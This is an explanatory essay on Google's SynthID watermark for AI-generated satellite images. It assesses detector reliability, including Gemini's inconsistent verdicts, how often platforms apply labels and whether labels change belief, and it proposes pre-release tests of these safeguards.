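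The second check used software from Hive, an AI-detection company. PC Gamer reports that van Ess submitted a clip of himself making the border picture, and that Hive put the chance that it was real at 99.2 per cent. Tech Brew gives the chance that it was AI as 0.8 per cent. Deepfake Watch says Hive scanned "one such visual", but it reports the result as a 1 per cent chance of being AI-generated video, and "create image" made still pictures. All three outlets therefore seem to be describing the same test.

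Hive's result isn't evidence of whether SynthID works, because a general AI detector looks for signs that a machine generated something and does not read Google's watermark. Hive was even right in a sense, since the clip was a genuine recording of a screen. But its score would still mislead a viewer who wanted to know whether refugees had really gathered at the border.

BBC Verify did the third check and got Gemini to call its fakes real, according to Deepfake Watch. Politis' *BBC*, a summary from a Cypriot news outlet, says more mildly that some detection systems were not always effective. Gemini's error is the most damaging result for Google, because Google had told people to use Gemini for such checks. But it doesn't prove that the watermark was missing, because Gemini does more than look for watermarks.

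### A chatbot as a watermark detector

When Google opened the check to everyone in 2025, it told people to upload a picture and ask whether AI had made it (Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Gemini would look for SynthID and also "use its own reasoning", according to Google's instructions as quoted by Mind Matters. The answer can therefore combine a technical measurement with a chatbot's opinion, and users may not know which they are getting.

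*Gemini's AI image detector only scratches the surface* found that Gemini's check for the SynthID watermark worked well on Google's own images, including a screenshot, but that asking Gemini about a picture without the watermark was "almost worthless". If the check failed to run on the BBC's fakes, Gemini may have relied on their appearance and mistaken them for real images, as a person might.

Google had reason to expect this problem. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, although another official photograph of the same scene showed her composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that when its journalists asked Gemini about the picture, it first answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, both in the posted file and in a cropped and re-encoded copy. When they asked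 again, Gemini called the picture "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID. Less than an hour later, its answer was that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

The White House didn't dispute that somebody had doctored the picture, so the second answer was wrong. Nobody outside Google could tell which of the other two answers was right, because the public had no other easy way to check for the watermark.

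Schenk (2026), the fact-checker who had exposed the Bahrain fake, found a second problem that summer after noticing that Gemini contradicted itself about one video. In *Warning*, he describes uploading a real file and an AI-generated one in different orders in four separate chats. When he asked about the second file, Gemini repeated its answer about the first, so it labelled fakes as real and real pictures as fake. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and he confirmed this in his own tests. That was two weeks before the Google Earth launch, so this fault probably doesn't explain the BBC's result.

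A better detector would report only whether it found the mark or couldn't read the file, and would never call a picture authentic. OpenAI offers a SynthID detector on a separate website, which at least prevents a chatbot from garbling the result. Google also has a separate detector, but Schenk found that it was open only to journalists and media professionals, who had to join a waiting list. Railway controllers and fire chiefs, who may have to act on a picture within minutes, would also benefit from access.

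People who do check may also use the wrong tool. OpenAI now puts SynthID in its images, but in July Gemini could still recognise only content from Google's tools. ADM+S's *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, from an Australian research centre, criticises detectors more broadly for being specific to particular models. Someone with a suspicious picture has to guess which company's software made it, or try several detectors.

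Still, SynthID can be very useful to professionals. In July 2026, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed went viral, and the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in it (eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026)). Finding a watermark can settle a dispute about an image faster than analysing its shadows. This is useful for edited satellite images, which contain fewer visible errors for fact-checkers to find. A professor of cartography at University College London wrote in Stuff that he asked ChatGPT for a satellite picture of a flooded London and found misshapen buildings and wonky roads. An edit of a real satellite image would have left most of the buildings and roads intact.

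But many people had shared the McConnell picture before Snopes checked it. Google says it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos and that people have used the check in Gemini 50 million times. That is one check for every 2,000 marked items. This suggests that very few viewers check, though it isn't a true checking rate, since people also check unmarked pictures and most generated images deceive nobody.

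### Whether social networks show the label

A social network could read the mark and display a label for its users. In October 2025 the Washington Post tested this by uploading a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to click on the description to find the notice.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit the same month. It published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of the posts.

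Since these audits, Google has announced that it is bringing SynthID checks to Search and Chrome, and Meta plans to label photographs on Instagram whose Content Credentials show that a camera took them. Neither change guarantees that a fake satellite picture gets a label in someone's feed. A launch team should repeat the audit with its own pictures, which would take two people a few days. Google could start with YouTube, since it owns both the generator and the platform.

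Public audits also miss images shared in private messages. A fabricated picture of a burning refinery may reach people through a family group chat, where the only safeguard is a visible mark, if nobody has cropped it out.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Even when a label appears, it may not have the intended effect. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false.

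People were reasonable to treat the two labels differently, because AI can write a true headline. "Made with AI" would also be ambiguous on pictures from a map, where it could mean that software sharpened a genuine view. "This event did not happen" is much harder to misunderstand. Google could have used that wording, because it knew that every picture from "create image" showed something invented.

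Labelling only some fakes can also make the rest more believable. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. Participants became more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. If platforms label 30 per cent of AI pictures, the other 70 per cent could become slightly more convincing than if none were labelled.

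A warning can also fail when people believe it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who were warned beforehand that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt. A fake picture of a bombed hospital might influence people similarly, though none of these experiments used satellite images.

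Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose 1,000 people see fakes uploaded with their marks intact. At Indicator's rate, about 300 would be shown a label. If half of those people notice it and a third of that half change their minds, the label corrects 50 people. The half and the third are guesses, but a perfect watermark wouldn't improve the result much while platforms show so few labels.

### Testing the safeguards before release

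A launch team can measure most of this in advance. It could take 60 images from the feature and 60 genuine images of the same places, then prepare four versions of each, for a total of 480 files: the original, a screenshot, a crop without the visible mark, and a copy saved after posting it on a social network. Testers would check each file three times, each time in a fresh session, using the tool the company plans to recommend to the public. Repeating the checks could reveal the kind of inconsistency that The Intercept found. Testers should also record whether the social network displayed a label.

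The genuine views test for false alarms, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence. Sixty pictures are too few. By the rule of three, a detector that flags none of the 60 could still wrongly flag 5 per cent of real pictures. If a newsroom used a detector with that error rate to check 1,000 pictures from a war, 50 of them fakes from the tool, and it caught 90 per cent of the fakes, it would flag 45 fakes and about 48 real pictures. More than half of the flagged pictures would be real. A map company has plenty of genuine satellite views and can easily run 3,000 of them through the detector. If it flagged none, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

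The team also has to test on viewers who never check images, since they are the large majority. It could show people the fakes in a mock social media feed, then ask what had happened in the places shown. One group would see the fakes with the visible mark, and another would see them with the mark cropped out. With about 390 people in each group, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who believe the fakes.

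This experiment doesn't need a separate group for SynthID, because the watermark doesn't affect people who never check for it. Forgers will choose the cropped version, so the release decision should depend on how many people believe that version.
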